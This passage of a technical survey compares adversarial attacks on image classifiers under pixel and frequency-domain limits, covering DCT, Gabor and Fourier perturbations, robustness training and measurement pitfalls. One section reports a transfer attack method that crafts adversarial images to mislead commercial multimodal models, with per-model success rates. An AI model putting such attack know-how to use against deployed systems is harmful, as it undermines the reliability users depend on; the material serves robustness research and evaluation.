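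The paper prints the formula for the orthonormal DCT, under which a coefficient limit of 0.003 lets a pixel change by at most 6.98 × 0.003 = 0.021. The reported change of 0.122 is almost six times larger and would require a coefficient limit of at least 0.0175, so the code must have used some scaling that the formula leaves out.

Most likely, they multiplied 0.003 by the width of the coefficients' range, since they describe the limit as 0.003 "of the frequency range". That width would have to be at least 5.83. Elsewhere they sort coefficients into intervals between −3 and 3, a range of width 6, which gives a ceiling of 0.126, just above the reported maximum. The full range of the DC coefficient, for pixels between 0 and 1, has a width of 8 and gives a ceiling of 0.168, which is also compatible with that maximum.

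A quite different assumption fits the numbers even better, so a good match doesn't settle which scaling was used. If each coefficient is the height of its wave, and 0.003 is a truncated 1/255, the ceiling is 0.122 to three decimal places. Liao and colleagues state neither scaling, and Liao (2022), a master's thesis with the same title, is closed to the public. Until someone checks the code, 0.122 is best treated as a measurement of that attack, not as a conversion factor for the DCT.

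With a limit of 0.003, Liao and colleagues' coefficient attack reduced the ordinary classifiers to almost 0% accuracy, far below their accuracy under the pixel attack with the same numerical limit. But because of the scaling, the coefficient attack could change pixels about 40 times as much. Liao and colleagues point out that the two limits are far from equivalent.

### Training under one limit and attacking under the other

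Awasthi and colleagues tested whether protection under one limit carries over to the other. They trained two ResNet-50 classifiers that read pixels, one on adversarial examples made under an ℓ∞ limit in pixels and the other on examples made under an ℓ∞ limit in DCT coefficients. They then attacked each classifier under both limits on CIFAR-10. The limit was 0.06 in each space, and the test attacks took 40 PGD steps.

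| Trained against | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under pixel attack | Under DCT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks | 80.2% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| DCT attacks | 74.9% | 11.8% | 51.9% |
| Six kinds of attack | 80.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |

Each of the first two classifiers did best against the attack it was trained on, and the one trained on DCT attacks had almost no protection against pixel attacks. The shapes of the two cubes suggest why. Suppose the DCT is orthonormal and covers a whole 32×32 colour channel. The pixel attacker can brighten every pixel by 0.06, which moves the DC coefficient by 1.92. The DCT attacker can move that coefficient by only 0.06, which changes the brightness of each pixel by about half an 8-bit level. A classifier trained on DCT attacks is therefore never trained on smooth changes as large as a pixel attacker can make.

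An attacker whose limit is set in DCT coefficients can make large changes to individual pixels. In theory, a limit of 0.06 per coefficient allows a pixel to change by 1.59, more than the whole pixel range. A typical attack would change pixels much less. If every coefficient changed by 0.06 with a random sign, about a third of the pixels would change by more than 0.06, and the largest change would be around 0.2. Awasthi and colleagues show DCT attacks on CIFAR-10 that they consider imperceptible, although some pixels change by much more than 0.03, the amount usually accepted as imperceptible on that dataset.

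The ℓ2 results support the assumption that the DCT was orthonormal. The classifier in the last row of the table scored 71.3% under a pixel ℓ2 attack and 71.2% under a DCT ℓ2 attack, as expected if the two limits permit the same images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corresponding figures were 71.8% and 84.5%. The gap may come from clipping, because many MNIST pixels are completely black and the DCT attack clips only after it has found its perturbation.

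### Training against both

The last row of the table comes from a method that trains against several attacks at once. Awasthi and colleagues use ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks in each of the two spaces, which gives six losses $L_i$, and try to minimise the worst one:

$$\min_\theta\max_iL_i(\theta).$$

Training on all six attacks for every image would be slow, so they train on one at a time and choose harder attacks more often:

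1. Give each attack a weight $w_i=1$.
2. For each batch of images, pick an attack with probability proportional to its weight and train on the adversarial examples it produces.
3. After every five passes through the training data, measure each $L_i$ on held-out images and multiply $w_i$ by $e^{\eta L_i}$, where $\eta$ is a constant. Attacks that still do well gain weight.
4. After 200 passes, average the parameters of the last three saved networks.

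This is the multiplicative weights method from game theory. One player chooses the network and the other chooses the attack, and repeated play approaches the network with the best worst-case performance. The guarantee requires a nearly optimal solution to each weighted training problem, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. It also applies to a combination of many networks, and averaging their parameters instead is a practical shortcut.

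Compared with training on pixel attacks alone, the method reduced accuracy under pixel attack from 44.0% to 39.1% but raised accuracy under DCT attack from 27.3% to 42.3%. Training took 9.5 hours instead of 7.7. Accuracy against the worst of the six attacks was 39.1% with this method, 30.0% when training used the attacks in a fixed rotation, and 34.6% when it always used the currently worst attack. When the attacker could try all six on each image and needed only one to work, the method's accuracy was 36.2%.

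A model can thus gain protection under both limits with a moderate trade-off, but only if it is trained with both. The result gives no reason to prefer one limit over the other.

### An ellipsoidal limit from a Gabor frame

A limit on coefficients doesn't have to be a cube. Kouni and colleagues limit a weighted length of the coefficients of their Gabor frame. The frame takes a smooth window, slides it across the image, and measures waves inside the window at each position, so each coefficient describes both a place and a frequency. For an image change $\delta$ with coefficients $\Psi\delta$ and a diagonal matrix $D$ of positive weights, the limit is

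$$(\Psi\delta)^*D(\Psi\delta)=\delta^{\mathsf T}M\delta\le\varepsilon^2,\qquad M=\Psi^*D\Psi.$$

Frame elements that overlap heavily with the others get smaller weights, so that redundant elements don't use up the limit. If $\Psi$ were orthonormal and all the weights were 1, $M$ would be the identity and the constraint would be the ordinary ℓ2 limit. In general, the permitted changes form an ellipsoid that is long in directions where $M$ is small and short where $M$ is large.

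The attack is a version of PGD on pixels. From the pixel gradient $g$, it takes a step along $M^{-1}g$ (using the real part of $M$), which favours directions where the limit is loose. If the result leaves the ellipsoid, the attack replaces $\delta$ with the nearest point inside,

$$(I+2\lambda M)^{-1}\delta,$$

and finds by bisection the $\lambda$ that puts this point exactly on the boundary. For example, let $M$ have 4 and ¼ on its diagonal and let ε be 1, so the ellipse has half-widths of ½ and 2. The change (1, 1) lies outside it. The projection, with $\lambda\approx0.157$, gives (0.44, 0.93). It cuts the first entry by more than half and barely changes the second.

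Kouni and colleagues tested how well their attack transfers (how often adversarial images made for one model also fool others). They compared it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks designed to test the model it is run on, and with a version of PGD that selects Fourier frequencies. Both comparison attacks used an ℓ∞ limit in pixels. The table gives average transfer success, first at the main limit (4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100) and then at twice that limit. The defended models come from RobustBench, a public benchmark of classifiers built to resist attacks.

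| Models | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 74.5% → 75.4% | 33.6% → 44.0% | 32.8% → 42.7% |
| ImageNet, defended | 63.4% → 63.5% | 30.9% → 41.6% | 32.1% → 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 96.5% → 96.9% | 90.1% → 89.6% | 74.2% → 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 85.1% → 83.8% | 44.4% → 64.9% | 46.0% → 58.5% |

On the standard ImageNet models, the Gabor attack transferred more than twice as often as AutoAttack, although the two were almost equally successful against the models used to make the images. Kouni and colleagues think the Gabor attack transfers better because the structure of their perturbation limit steers it towards patterns that many networks rely on.

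### Did the attacks face equal limits?

That explanation would be more convincing if all three attacks had faced the same limit. An ellipsoid and a cube can't be equal, so Kouni and colleagues chose the size of the ellipsoid to give it the same volume as the cube. For $n$ pixels, this means

$$\varepsilon_{\text{Gabor}}=\eta\varepsilon,\qquad\eta=\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi e}}\,(\pi n\det M)^{1/2n}.$$

Two limits with equal volume can allow perturbations of very different sizes. An ellipse with half-widths of ½ and 2 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, yet it extends twice as far in one direction. Even a round limit would differ greatly from the cube. A ball with the same volume as an ℓ∞ cube has a radius of about $0.48\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, which is 108ε for one colour channel of a 224×224 image. With ε = 4/255, the ball would let an attacker change a single pixel by 1.7, so only the pixel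 range would limit the change, while AutoAttack may change no pixel by more than 0.016. The cube, however, allows perturbations with about twice the ℓ2 length that the ball allows.

Kouni and colleagues cite *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) for this way of matching limits. Araujo and colleagues prove that the overlap between a cube and a ball of equal volume shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, their formula puts the overlap below about one part in 10¹³. (They list a far smaller number, which doesn't follow from the formula.) They also measured real attacks on an undefended classifier, with limits of 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 0.8 in ℓ2, which have matching volumes. The ℓ2 attack changed its most altered pixel by 0.075 on average, well over the ℓ∞ limit, and the ℓ∞ attack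 reached an average ℓ2 length of 1.40, well over the ℓ2 limit.

The settings of the Gabor frame can make the mismatch much larger. The window is as wide as the image, and the spacing between frequencies is half that width, which leaves only two waves, one constant and one that alternates from pixel to pixel. Waves with frequencies between these two produce very small coefficients, so the limit hardly restricts them. In a row of 32 pixels, if the window wraps around at the edges, the largest eight-cycle wave the ellipsoid allows has an ℓ2 norm nearly 1,500 times that of the largest uniform change in brightness.

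The transfer results also suggest that the limit, ε, did not control the strength of the Gabor attack as it did for the other attacks. Doubling ε raised AutoAttack's success on standard ImageNet models by about 10 percentage points but raised the Gabor attack's success by less than one, and on defended CIFAR-100 models the Gabor attack's success fell slightly. Perhaps the ellipsoid was already so large that the attack rarely reached its boundary, though success may also have levelled off for other reasons.

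Kouni and colleagues also compare image quality using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, and their attack scores slightly higher than the others on the example images they show. This is some evidence that it doesn't outperform them by making much larger changes. But they don't report the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size of the finished perturbations, and larger changes generally transfer better, as the other two attacks mostly did when their limit doubled. The result shows that this attack transfers very well with this limit, but not that the Gabor structure is the reason.

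### The case for each space

The main argument for a pixel limit is that the attacker usually has to deliver an image, and the rules for valid images already apply to pixels. A pixel limit also means the same thing for every model, so a researcher can use it to compare a pixel model, an 8×8 DCT model and a Fourier model without deciding how to scale the coefficients.

The variables an attacker searches over and the space in which the limit applies are separate choices, so an attacker can search over frequencies while limiting the perturbation in pixels. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) confines perturbations mostly to chosen DCT patterns while keeping the usual ℓ∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255.

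Coefficient limits make more sense for a coefficient attacker. They can also give stronger guarantees for truncated models. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, study classifiers with a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction will not change, with high probability. An ℓ2 radius of $r$ normally guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $r/\sqrt n$, because that is the largest cube that fits inside the ball. If the classifier first applies a projection $\Pi$, the divisor becomes

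$$\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}=\max_{\|x\|_\infty\le1}\|\Pi x\|_2,$$

which can be smaller than $\sqrt n$.

For a model that keeps $k$ coefficients of an orthonormal DCT, the divisor under a coefficient limit is $\sqrt k$, because changes to the other coefficients have no effect. Under a pixel limit, it stays at $\sqrt n$ if the model keeps the DC coefficient, because that coefficient preserves the full length of a uniform brightness change. With 32 coefficients kept out of 10,000, the divisor is 5.7 under the coefficient limit and 100 under the pixel limit. The coefficient guarantee is numerically much larger, but it covers an attacker who can barely change the overall brightness.

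People notice some frequencies more than others, which is a perceptual reason to set the limit in coefficients. A pixel limit can't account for this, since it treats a smooth shadow and fine noise alike if their largest pixel changes are equal. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues argue that models need robustness in the DCT basis too, and the DCT attacks on CIFAR-10 show that a large change to a few pixels may escape notice.

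Liao and colleagues, however, found their coefficient attacks more visible than pixel attacks, with a periodic pattern across the image. The two groups' changes may have been similar in size. If the scaling inferred from the 0.122 figure is right, the limit of 0.01 in Liao's example image lets each coefficient change by about 0.058, close to the 0.06 that Awasthi and colleagues used. But Liao's images were much larger than the 32×32 pictures in CIFAR-10, and Liao's group applied the DCT to separate 8×8 blocks. Both groups judged visibility from example images, so neither result shows what people would notice in general.

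There is also no particular reason to expect a uniform coefficient limit to match human vision. It allows the same change at every frequency, including frequencies that are almost absent from the original image. Liao and colleagues observed that an image's coefficients normally cluster around zero, and that a coefficient attack splits the cluster into two peaks near the positive and negative limits. A simple decision tree based on the number of coefficients in each of five intervals detected all of these attacks, although the attacker wasn't trying to evade it.

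For the limits to match human perception, each frequency needs its own limit $\varepsilon_k$, as in *Perception Improvement for Free*. Pixel $i$ can then change by at most $\sum_k\varepsilon_k|T_{k,i}|$, so the researcher can still calculate the effect of these limits in pixels.

A limit on phase has no fixed equivalent in pixels. Shifting the phase of a coefficient of magnitude $r$ by an angle $\theta$ changes the coefficient by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, so the same phase limit allows larger changes in a high-contrast image than in a low-contrast one. Kim (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacks pixels, Fourier magnitudes and Fourier phases, and reports that transformers tend to be more vulnerable to changes in magnitude and phase.

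For most experiments on models that read coefficients, a pixel limit is the better choice because the usual aim is to compare these models with ones that read pixels. If the transform is orthonormal and complete, an ℓ2 limit is the same in pixels and coefficients. A coefficient limit is appropriate if the attacker controls the coefficients, or if the limits reflect measured human sensitivity.

### What a report should state

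A reader needs the following details to compare one attack with another:

- the norm, the value of ε, and whether it applies to pixels, coefficients, magnitudes or phases
- the pixel scale, since a limit of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1
- the transform, its block size and its normalisation, including any later division by a range or standard deviation
- the colour space, because a limit of ε on brightness and both colour channels lets the blue value change by up to 2.77ε
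- when the attack clips to the valid pixel range, and whether the stated limit still holds afterwards
- the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes of the finished perturbations in pixels, with averages and maximums

If the limits have different shapes, the measured perturbation sizes are the most useful thing to report. They would have shown whether the Gabor perturbations were larger than AutoAttack's, and by how much.

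A researcher can also count how many attacks found under one limit satisfy the other. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) does this for several norms. Most of its ℓ1 ball lies inside its ℓ∞ cube, but none of the ℓ1 attacks it found were inside the cube, because attacks tend to end up at the extremes of the permitted set. Counting attacks can therefore reveal a difference that comparing volumes would miss.

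*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) is a good example of how to state a limit. For images scaled from 0 to 1, it gives the total $\ell_1$ budget, the largest change allowed to any one value and the pixel range as a single set of conditions. It treats an attacker with a lower cap on individual values as weaker, even when the total budget is the same.

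## Does optimising over coefficients find different attacks from optimising over pixels?

An attacker can move the pixels along the pixel gradient, or move the coefficients along the coefficient gradient and convert the result back to pixels. Both methods produce the same image if the transform is orthonormal, both take plain gradient steps, and both have the same perturbation limit, set in pixels.

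### The proof

Wang, Cornelius and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective*, proved this in a few lines. Let $z=Tx$ be the coefficients and $g=T\nabla_xL$ the coefficient gradient. A step of size $\alpha$ on the coefficients, followed by the inverse transform, gives

$$T^{\mathsf T}(z+\alpha g)=T^{\mathsf T}Tx+\alpha T^{\mathsf T}T\,\nabla_xL=x+\alpha\nabla_xL.$$

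The algebra is the same whether the network reads pixels, as theirs did, or coefficients. It also holds with momentum, which replaces each gradient with a running average of recent ones, because averaging is linear. Clipping to a pixel limit makes no difference either, provided both attackers clip the pixels. The result extends to a model that reads only $k$ coefficients, because a plain pixel step changes those coefficients by $\alpha T_kT_k^{\mathsf T}g=\alpha g$, as a step on the coefficients would.

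### What breaks the equivalence

PGD's usual ℓ∞ step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and taking signs before a rotation gives a different result from taking them after it. The table uses the earlier example of the two-pixel DCT with the coefficient gradient (0.3, −0.4). The last column is the rise in loss predicted from the gradient.

| Step | Change in pixels | Change in coefficients | Predicted rise |
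|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the pixel gradient | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.414) | 0.566 |
| Sign of the coefficient gradient | (0, 1.414) | (1, −1) | 0.700 |
| The same, clipped to a pixel limit of 1 | (0, 1) | (0.707, −0.707) | 0.495 |

The first two steps have the same length but point 45 degrees apart. Each is the best first-order step under an ℓ∞ limit of 1 in its own space. An attacker who takes the sign of the coefficient gradient while working under a pixel limit gets the step in the last row, which is worse than the ordinary pixel step.

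Scaling the coefficients also changes the attack. If the code multiplies coefficient $k$, whose gradient is $g_k$, by $d_k$, the scaled coefficient has gradient $g_k/d_k$. Converting the step back divides by $d_k$ again, so an attack with step size $\alpha$ moves that frequency by $\alpha g_k/d_k^2$. With an unweighted DCT, this is the same distortion as using the inverse in place of the transpose, and it shrinks the DC coefficient's step fourfold relative to most others. The effect is larger if the code divides coefficients by a JPEG quantisation table, where entries of 10 and 100 make the step sizes differ by a factor of 100 for equal gradients. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each variable's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, introduce similar factors that change during the attack.

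Masks and coefficient limits break the equivalence more directly. A mask forbids changes at some frequencies, and a coefficient limit clips each coefficient separately. A rule that treats each pixel separately can't do either.

### Spectral PGD on CIFAR-10

Spectral PGD, the coefficient attack by Wang and colleagues, takes plain gradient steps on DCT coefficients and clips the pixels after each step. They ran it against the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD, with a limit of 8 levels out of 255. The table gives the network's accuracy after different numbers of attack steps.

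| Attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, sign steps of 2 levels | 80.0% | 72.4% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| PGD, sign steps of 8 levels | 62.7% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 46.1% | 45.9% |
| Spectral PGD | 56.8% | 50.2% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 45.7% |

Spectral PGD is ahead at first, but the three attacks end within 0.3 points of one another. Wang and colleagues also ran PGD on the pixels without taking the sign of the gradient. Accuracy under this attack stayed within about 0.1 points of accuracy under spectral PGD at all 20 steps, so the early lead comes from dropping the sign, not from the DCT.

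Wang and colleagues use a step size of 75 million, which explains why dropping the sign helps. In the example they plot, the pixel gradients are at most a few millionths, but any pixel whose gradient exceeds about 0.0000001 moves by 8 levels or more before clipping. The first step is close to a sign step of size 8, except that pixels with very small gradients move less. Wang and colleagues suggest that these small gradients are the most likely to change sign later in the attack, so it is better not to move those pixels far early on.

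Results on other networks show that neither kind of step is always stronger. Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and attacked it at a limit of 16. Its accuracy was 28.9% under sign steps but 15.2% under spectral PGD, so an evaluation that used only sign steps would have overstated its robustness. Sign steps were stronger against one network on the MNIST digits, where accuracy at a limit of 0.4 was 1.1% under sign steps and 23.5% under spectral PGD. A plain step may stall where the gradient is close to zero, while a sign step keeps its full size.

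Spectral PGD also looked useful for training. With five attack steps per batch, the network trained on it scored 48.9% under PGD, compared with 45.0% for the network trained on ordinary PGD. But the ordinary version used steps of 2 levels, and steps of 8 had been much faster in the attack, so a larger step might have produced some of the same gain.

### Confining an attack to a frequency band

Attackers who work in coefficients usually do so to favour some frequencies over others. Let $M$ be a diagonal matrix with ones at the permitted frequencies and zeros elsewhere. Then $P=T^{\mathsf T}MT$ removes the forbidden frequencies from a perturbation.

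The simplest approach is to find an unrestricted perturbation $\delta$ and then submit $x+P\delta$. A better approach is to include the mask in the loss and maximise $L(x+P\delta)$, so that the attacker optimises the perturbation the network will receive. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is $P$ applied to the pixel gradient at $x+P\delta$.

Suppose the loss is linear with gradient (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ2 limit on the change is 1, and only the first coefficient may change. The best unrestricted change is (0.6, −0.8). Filtering it afterwards leaves (0.6, 0), which raises the loss by 0.18. If the attacker instead includes the mask in the loss, the optimisation uses the whole limit on the permitted coefficient and gives (1, 0), which raises the loss by 0.30. In a real network the gap can be larger, because the best value for one frequency may depend on changes at the others.

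It is hard to keep a perturbation within both a frequency band and an ℓ∞ pixel limit. If the attacker clips $\delta$ to ε and then applies the mask, the result stays in the band but may exceed ε. For example, if the mask keeps only the lowest-frequency component of a long square wave of height ε, the result has a height of 1.27ε. If the attacker filters the gradient and then takes the sign, the perturbation stays within ε but leaks into other frequencies. Clipping to the pixel range causes similar leakage. An ℓ2 step avoids the first two problems because it only rescales the filtered gradient.

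### Low frequencies and black-box search

The early experiments on band-limited attacks, from 2018 to 2021, used networks that read pixels. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) wanted to help black-box attackers, who can query a model but can't compute its gradients. These attackers often try random changes and keep those that work, which takes many queries when an image has 150,528 values.

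They changed only the coefficients in the lowest-frequency corner of a DCT of the whole image. To check that good attacks exist there, they first ran Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack with the same restriction on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Share of each frequency axis kept | Variables | Mean squared error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 100% |
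| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

The gradient-based attack still always worked with one sixty-fourth of the variables, but it needed 2.5 times the squared error.

The same figure may explain why the restriction helps an attacker who has no gradients. If the loss were roughly linear near the image, the squared error needed would be inversely proportional to the share of the gradient's energy in the band. A 2.5-fold increase would then mean that the band holds about 40% of the energy in only 1.6% of the dimensions. A random change within the band would align with the gradient about five times as well as random pixel noise, since $\sqrt{0.4\times64}\approx5$.

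In practice, the savings were smaller but still large. Guo and colleagues restricted the boundary attack to low-frequency noise. This attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. With the restriction, the median attack needed about 1,000 queries to make the change imperceptible, a quarter of the usual number. The same restriction halved the number of queries for a second method, which estimates the gradient from random samples.

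### When do low frequencies help an attacker who has gradients?

Sharma and colleagues asked in 2019 whether low-frequency attacks succeed because the band is small or because its frequencies are low. They built four masks for 299×299 ImageNet pictures. Each mask kept the same number of DCT coefficients, chosen from the low, middle or high frequencies or at random. The most used setting kept 18.3% of the coefficients. The attack was a version of PGD with momentum that could change each pixel by at most 16 levels when aiming for any wrong label, and 32 when aiming for a chosen one.

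The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting, so a smaller search space doesn't explain the effect. Whether it beat an unrestricted attack depended on the target:

- Against an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images), the low-frequency attack did better when success was hard, with a single step or a chosen wrong label. With ten steps and any wrong label, the unrestricted attack was about as good or slightly better.
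- Against the four best defences from a 2017 competition, it did much better. The winning defence, which cleaned each image before passing it to the adversarially trained network, gave no extra protection against low-frequency attacks.
- Against an ordinarily trained network, it did worse than the unrestricted attack, and it didn't improve transfer from one ordinary network to another.

The defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as the undefended ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training rarely produced low-frequency examples and so left the networks unprotected against them.

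On CIFAR-10, the restriction only weakened the attacks. The attacks targeted the network of Mądry and colleagues, which misclassifies 12.9% of unaltered images, and their success was measured by how often the network misclassified the altered ones.

| Coefficients kept per channel | White-box attack | Transfer from an adversarially trained network | Transfer from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
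| 32×32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24×24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16×16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8×8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4×4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The white-box attack achieved most of its effect with only a quarter of the coefficients. Attacks made on ordinary networks barely transferred to this network, regardless of the frequency band.

### One perturbation for every image

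In 2020, Deng and Karam studied universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most images. They set a separate limit on the change to each coefficient of an 8×8 DCT, based on a model of how much contrast people can see at that frequency. For 8-bit images, the limits run from 6.3 at some low-to-middle frequencies to 68.8 at the highest. They computed each pattern from 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested it on 50,000 others.

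The baseline was an existing universal attack that may change each pixel by up to 10 levels. These are the shares of predictions that changed:

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in pixels | 84.8% | 84.2% | 77.0% | 55.1% |
| Middle frequencies | 86.4% | 84.9% | 83.1% | 60.9% |
| Middle and high frequencies | 90.1% | 91.7% | 90.2% | 71.3% |
| All frequencies | 93.5% | 93.6% | 92.7% | 82.7% |

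Patterns made on ResNet-152 from middle and high frequencies also transferred well, changing 71% of predictions on average across four other networks, compared with 52% for the baseline. Adding low frequencies reduced the 71% to 69%.

The limits, however, were far from equal. If every coefficient reached its limit, the root-mean-square change per pixel would be 23.5 levels, more than twice what the baseline allows. Deng and Karam found that many higher-frequency coefficients stayed well inside their limits, so the actual patterns were smaller than that, but their size may still account for part of the improvement. The middle band contained 44 of the 64 coefficients, and the low and high bands 10 each, which may help explain why the middle band did best when they tested each band alone.

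### Transfer attacks and adaptive spectra in 2025 and 2026

More recent work focuses on transfer, since the weights of the most widely used models are secret. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, make adversarial images on three open image encoders, then try to get commercial models that accept text and pictures to describe them as a different picture. Before each sign step, they multiply each DCT coefficient of the gradient by $(1-d)^{1.5}$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the DC coefficient to 1 for the highest frequency. They argue that high frequencies in the gradient mostly reflect quirks of the encoders used to make the attack.

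They measured the filter's contribution by removing it, with a limit of 16 levels per pixel and 1,000 pairs of images.

| Target | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1% | 50.8% |

The filter raised attack success on two models and slightly lowered it on the third, for an average gain of 2.4 points. In a separate comparison on the same models, momentum raised average success from 38% to 60%, so the optimiser mattered far more than the filter. A gradual filter worked better than a sharp cut-off. Yuan and colleagues also match high-frequency components of the encoders' internal features, but those frequencies describe variation along a sequence of image patches and aren't frequencies of the image.

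Other recent attacks also favour low frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches over the compressed representation used by an image generator and reports perturbations concentrated near the DC coefficient. These perturbations transfer strongly, although the compared methods differ in total perturbation size. *IDATA* (2026) changes only the low-frequency part of a similar representation, arguing that high-frequency changes there add visible noise and waste the attacker's perturbation limit. *Season* (2026) instead separates the high-frequency part of the gradient and uses it to attack background textures, arguing that earlier methods discard too much of it. Kouni and colleagues point out that frequency attacks don't usually come from solving a stated optimisation problem, which makes their transfer hard to explain.

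Yoshida and Okuda replaced the fixed band with one that depends on the image. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes their method, Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), which appeared in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, then shapes its DCT spectrum to follow that of the input image. It can therefore hide more high-frequency noise in an image with strong fine texture than in a smooth one. Because IFAP constrains individual coefficients, the equivalence with plain pixel steps doesn't apply.

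In tests on house numbers, ordinary objects and textures such as fabric, IFAP's perturbations resembled the original images more closely than those of earlier attacks, and they still fooled a wide range of networks. Doshisha University also reports that the perturbations survive blurring and compression better. A new measure, frequency cosine similarity, compares the spectrum of the noise with that of the image. IFAP enforces that match, so a high score mainly confirms that the constraint works. The success rates and the other similarity measures are better evidence that the attack is useful.

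### Why studies disagree about which frequencies matter

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) found that adversarial perturbations were mostly high-frequency for every attack it tested on 200 CIFAR-10 images, and *MANI-Pure* (2025) found the same for common attacks in general. But *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that low-frequency attacks succeeded almost as often as high-frequency ones (79% vs. 82%) when it confined PGD to one band at a time on models that answer questions about images.

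These results are compatible, because an unrestricted attack may put most of its energy into high frequencies even when a low-frequency attack would also work. A defence that removes high frequencies could therefore stop the unrestricted attack but leave the model open to the low-frequency one. Wang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from a single image, whose gradient had large entries at both low and high frequencies.

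The choice of measure can also exaggerate the role of high frequencies. The 2020 study divides the change in each coefficient by its original value. Natural images have large low-frequency coefficients and small high-frequency ones. A change of 4 is 0.5% of a coefficient of 800 but 200% of a coefficient of 2. A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would therefore look overwhelmingly high-frequency.

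Real differences remain after allowing for the measure, and the training data explain some of them. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks with DCT-PGD, which filters the gradient to chosen frequencies and then takes its sign. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against an ordinary network and low-frequency attacks worked best against an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet, the network's response was concentrated in low and middle frequencies even before adversarial training. The datasets differed in the same way with another architecture and with shrunken ImageNet pictures, so image size alone doesn't explain the difference.

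A second experiment by Maiya and colleagues suggests a reason. They trained networks on images after randomly dropping 90% of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the spectrum. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. A network can apparently learn the CIFAR-10 labels largely from higher frequencies, and a network that relies on them can be attacked through them. Much of the early evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency came from CIFAR-10.

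When Maiya and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples confined to one frequency, the networks resisted attacks at that frequency. Training on middle or high frequencies also protected against attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training on low frequencies protected against fewer. This fits the suggestion that adversarial training leaves networks vulnerable to perturbations that its examples rarely include.

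Architecture seems to make a difference too. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) passed finished adversarial images through a low-pass filter and gradually let in higher frequencies. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks' accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. With vision transformers, the adversarial images did damage even with only low and middle frequencies. Adversarially trained convolutional networks behaved more like the transformers. Chen and colleagues confirmed the result for convolutional networks by swapping frequency bands between natural and adversarial images.

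Their method shows which parts of an existing perturbation make it effective. It can't show that a model is safe at the other frequencies, because the attacker didn't optimise for the filtered image. They recommend that defenders of convolutional networks concentrate on middle and high frequencies, but an attacker who knew about such a defence could include the filter in the loss.

The results conflict most sharply on ImageNet. Sharma and colleagues found that defended networks had almost no advantage against low-frequency attacks, while Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum. Sharma's defended network had learned from adversarial examples made on other networks, and Maiya's from examples made on itself throughout training. Sharma's attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 levels and Maiya's by up to 4, which probably also explains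 why Sharma and colleagues could see their low-frequency perturbations and Maiya and colleagues could not see theirs.

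## What happens when the path to the model includes rounding or compression?

A fixed transform layer gives exact gradients because the transform is linear. But many systems also round values. A JPEG encoder rounds every coefficient, and saving an image as 8-bit values rounds every pixel. If the attacker's code includes this rounding unmodified, the gradient is zero at every pixel and PGD never changes the image.

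### One coefficient through JPEG quantisation

JPEG divides a coefficient $c$ by its table entry $q$ and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by $q$ again, so the coefficient that comes out is

$$\hat c=q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q).$$

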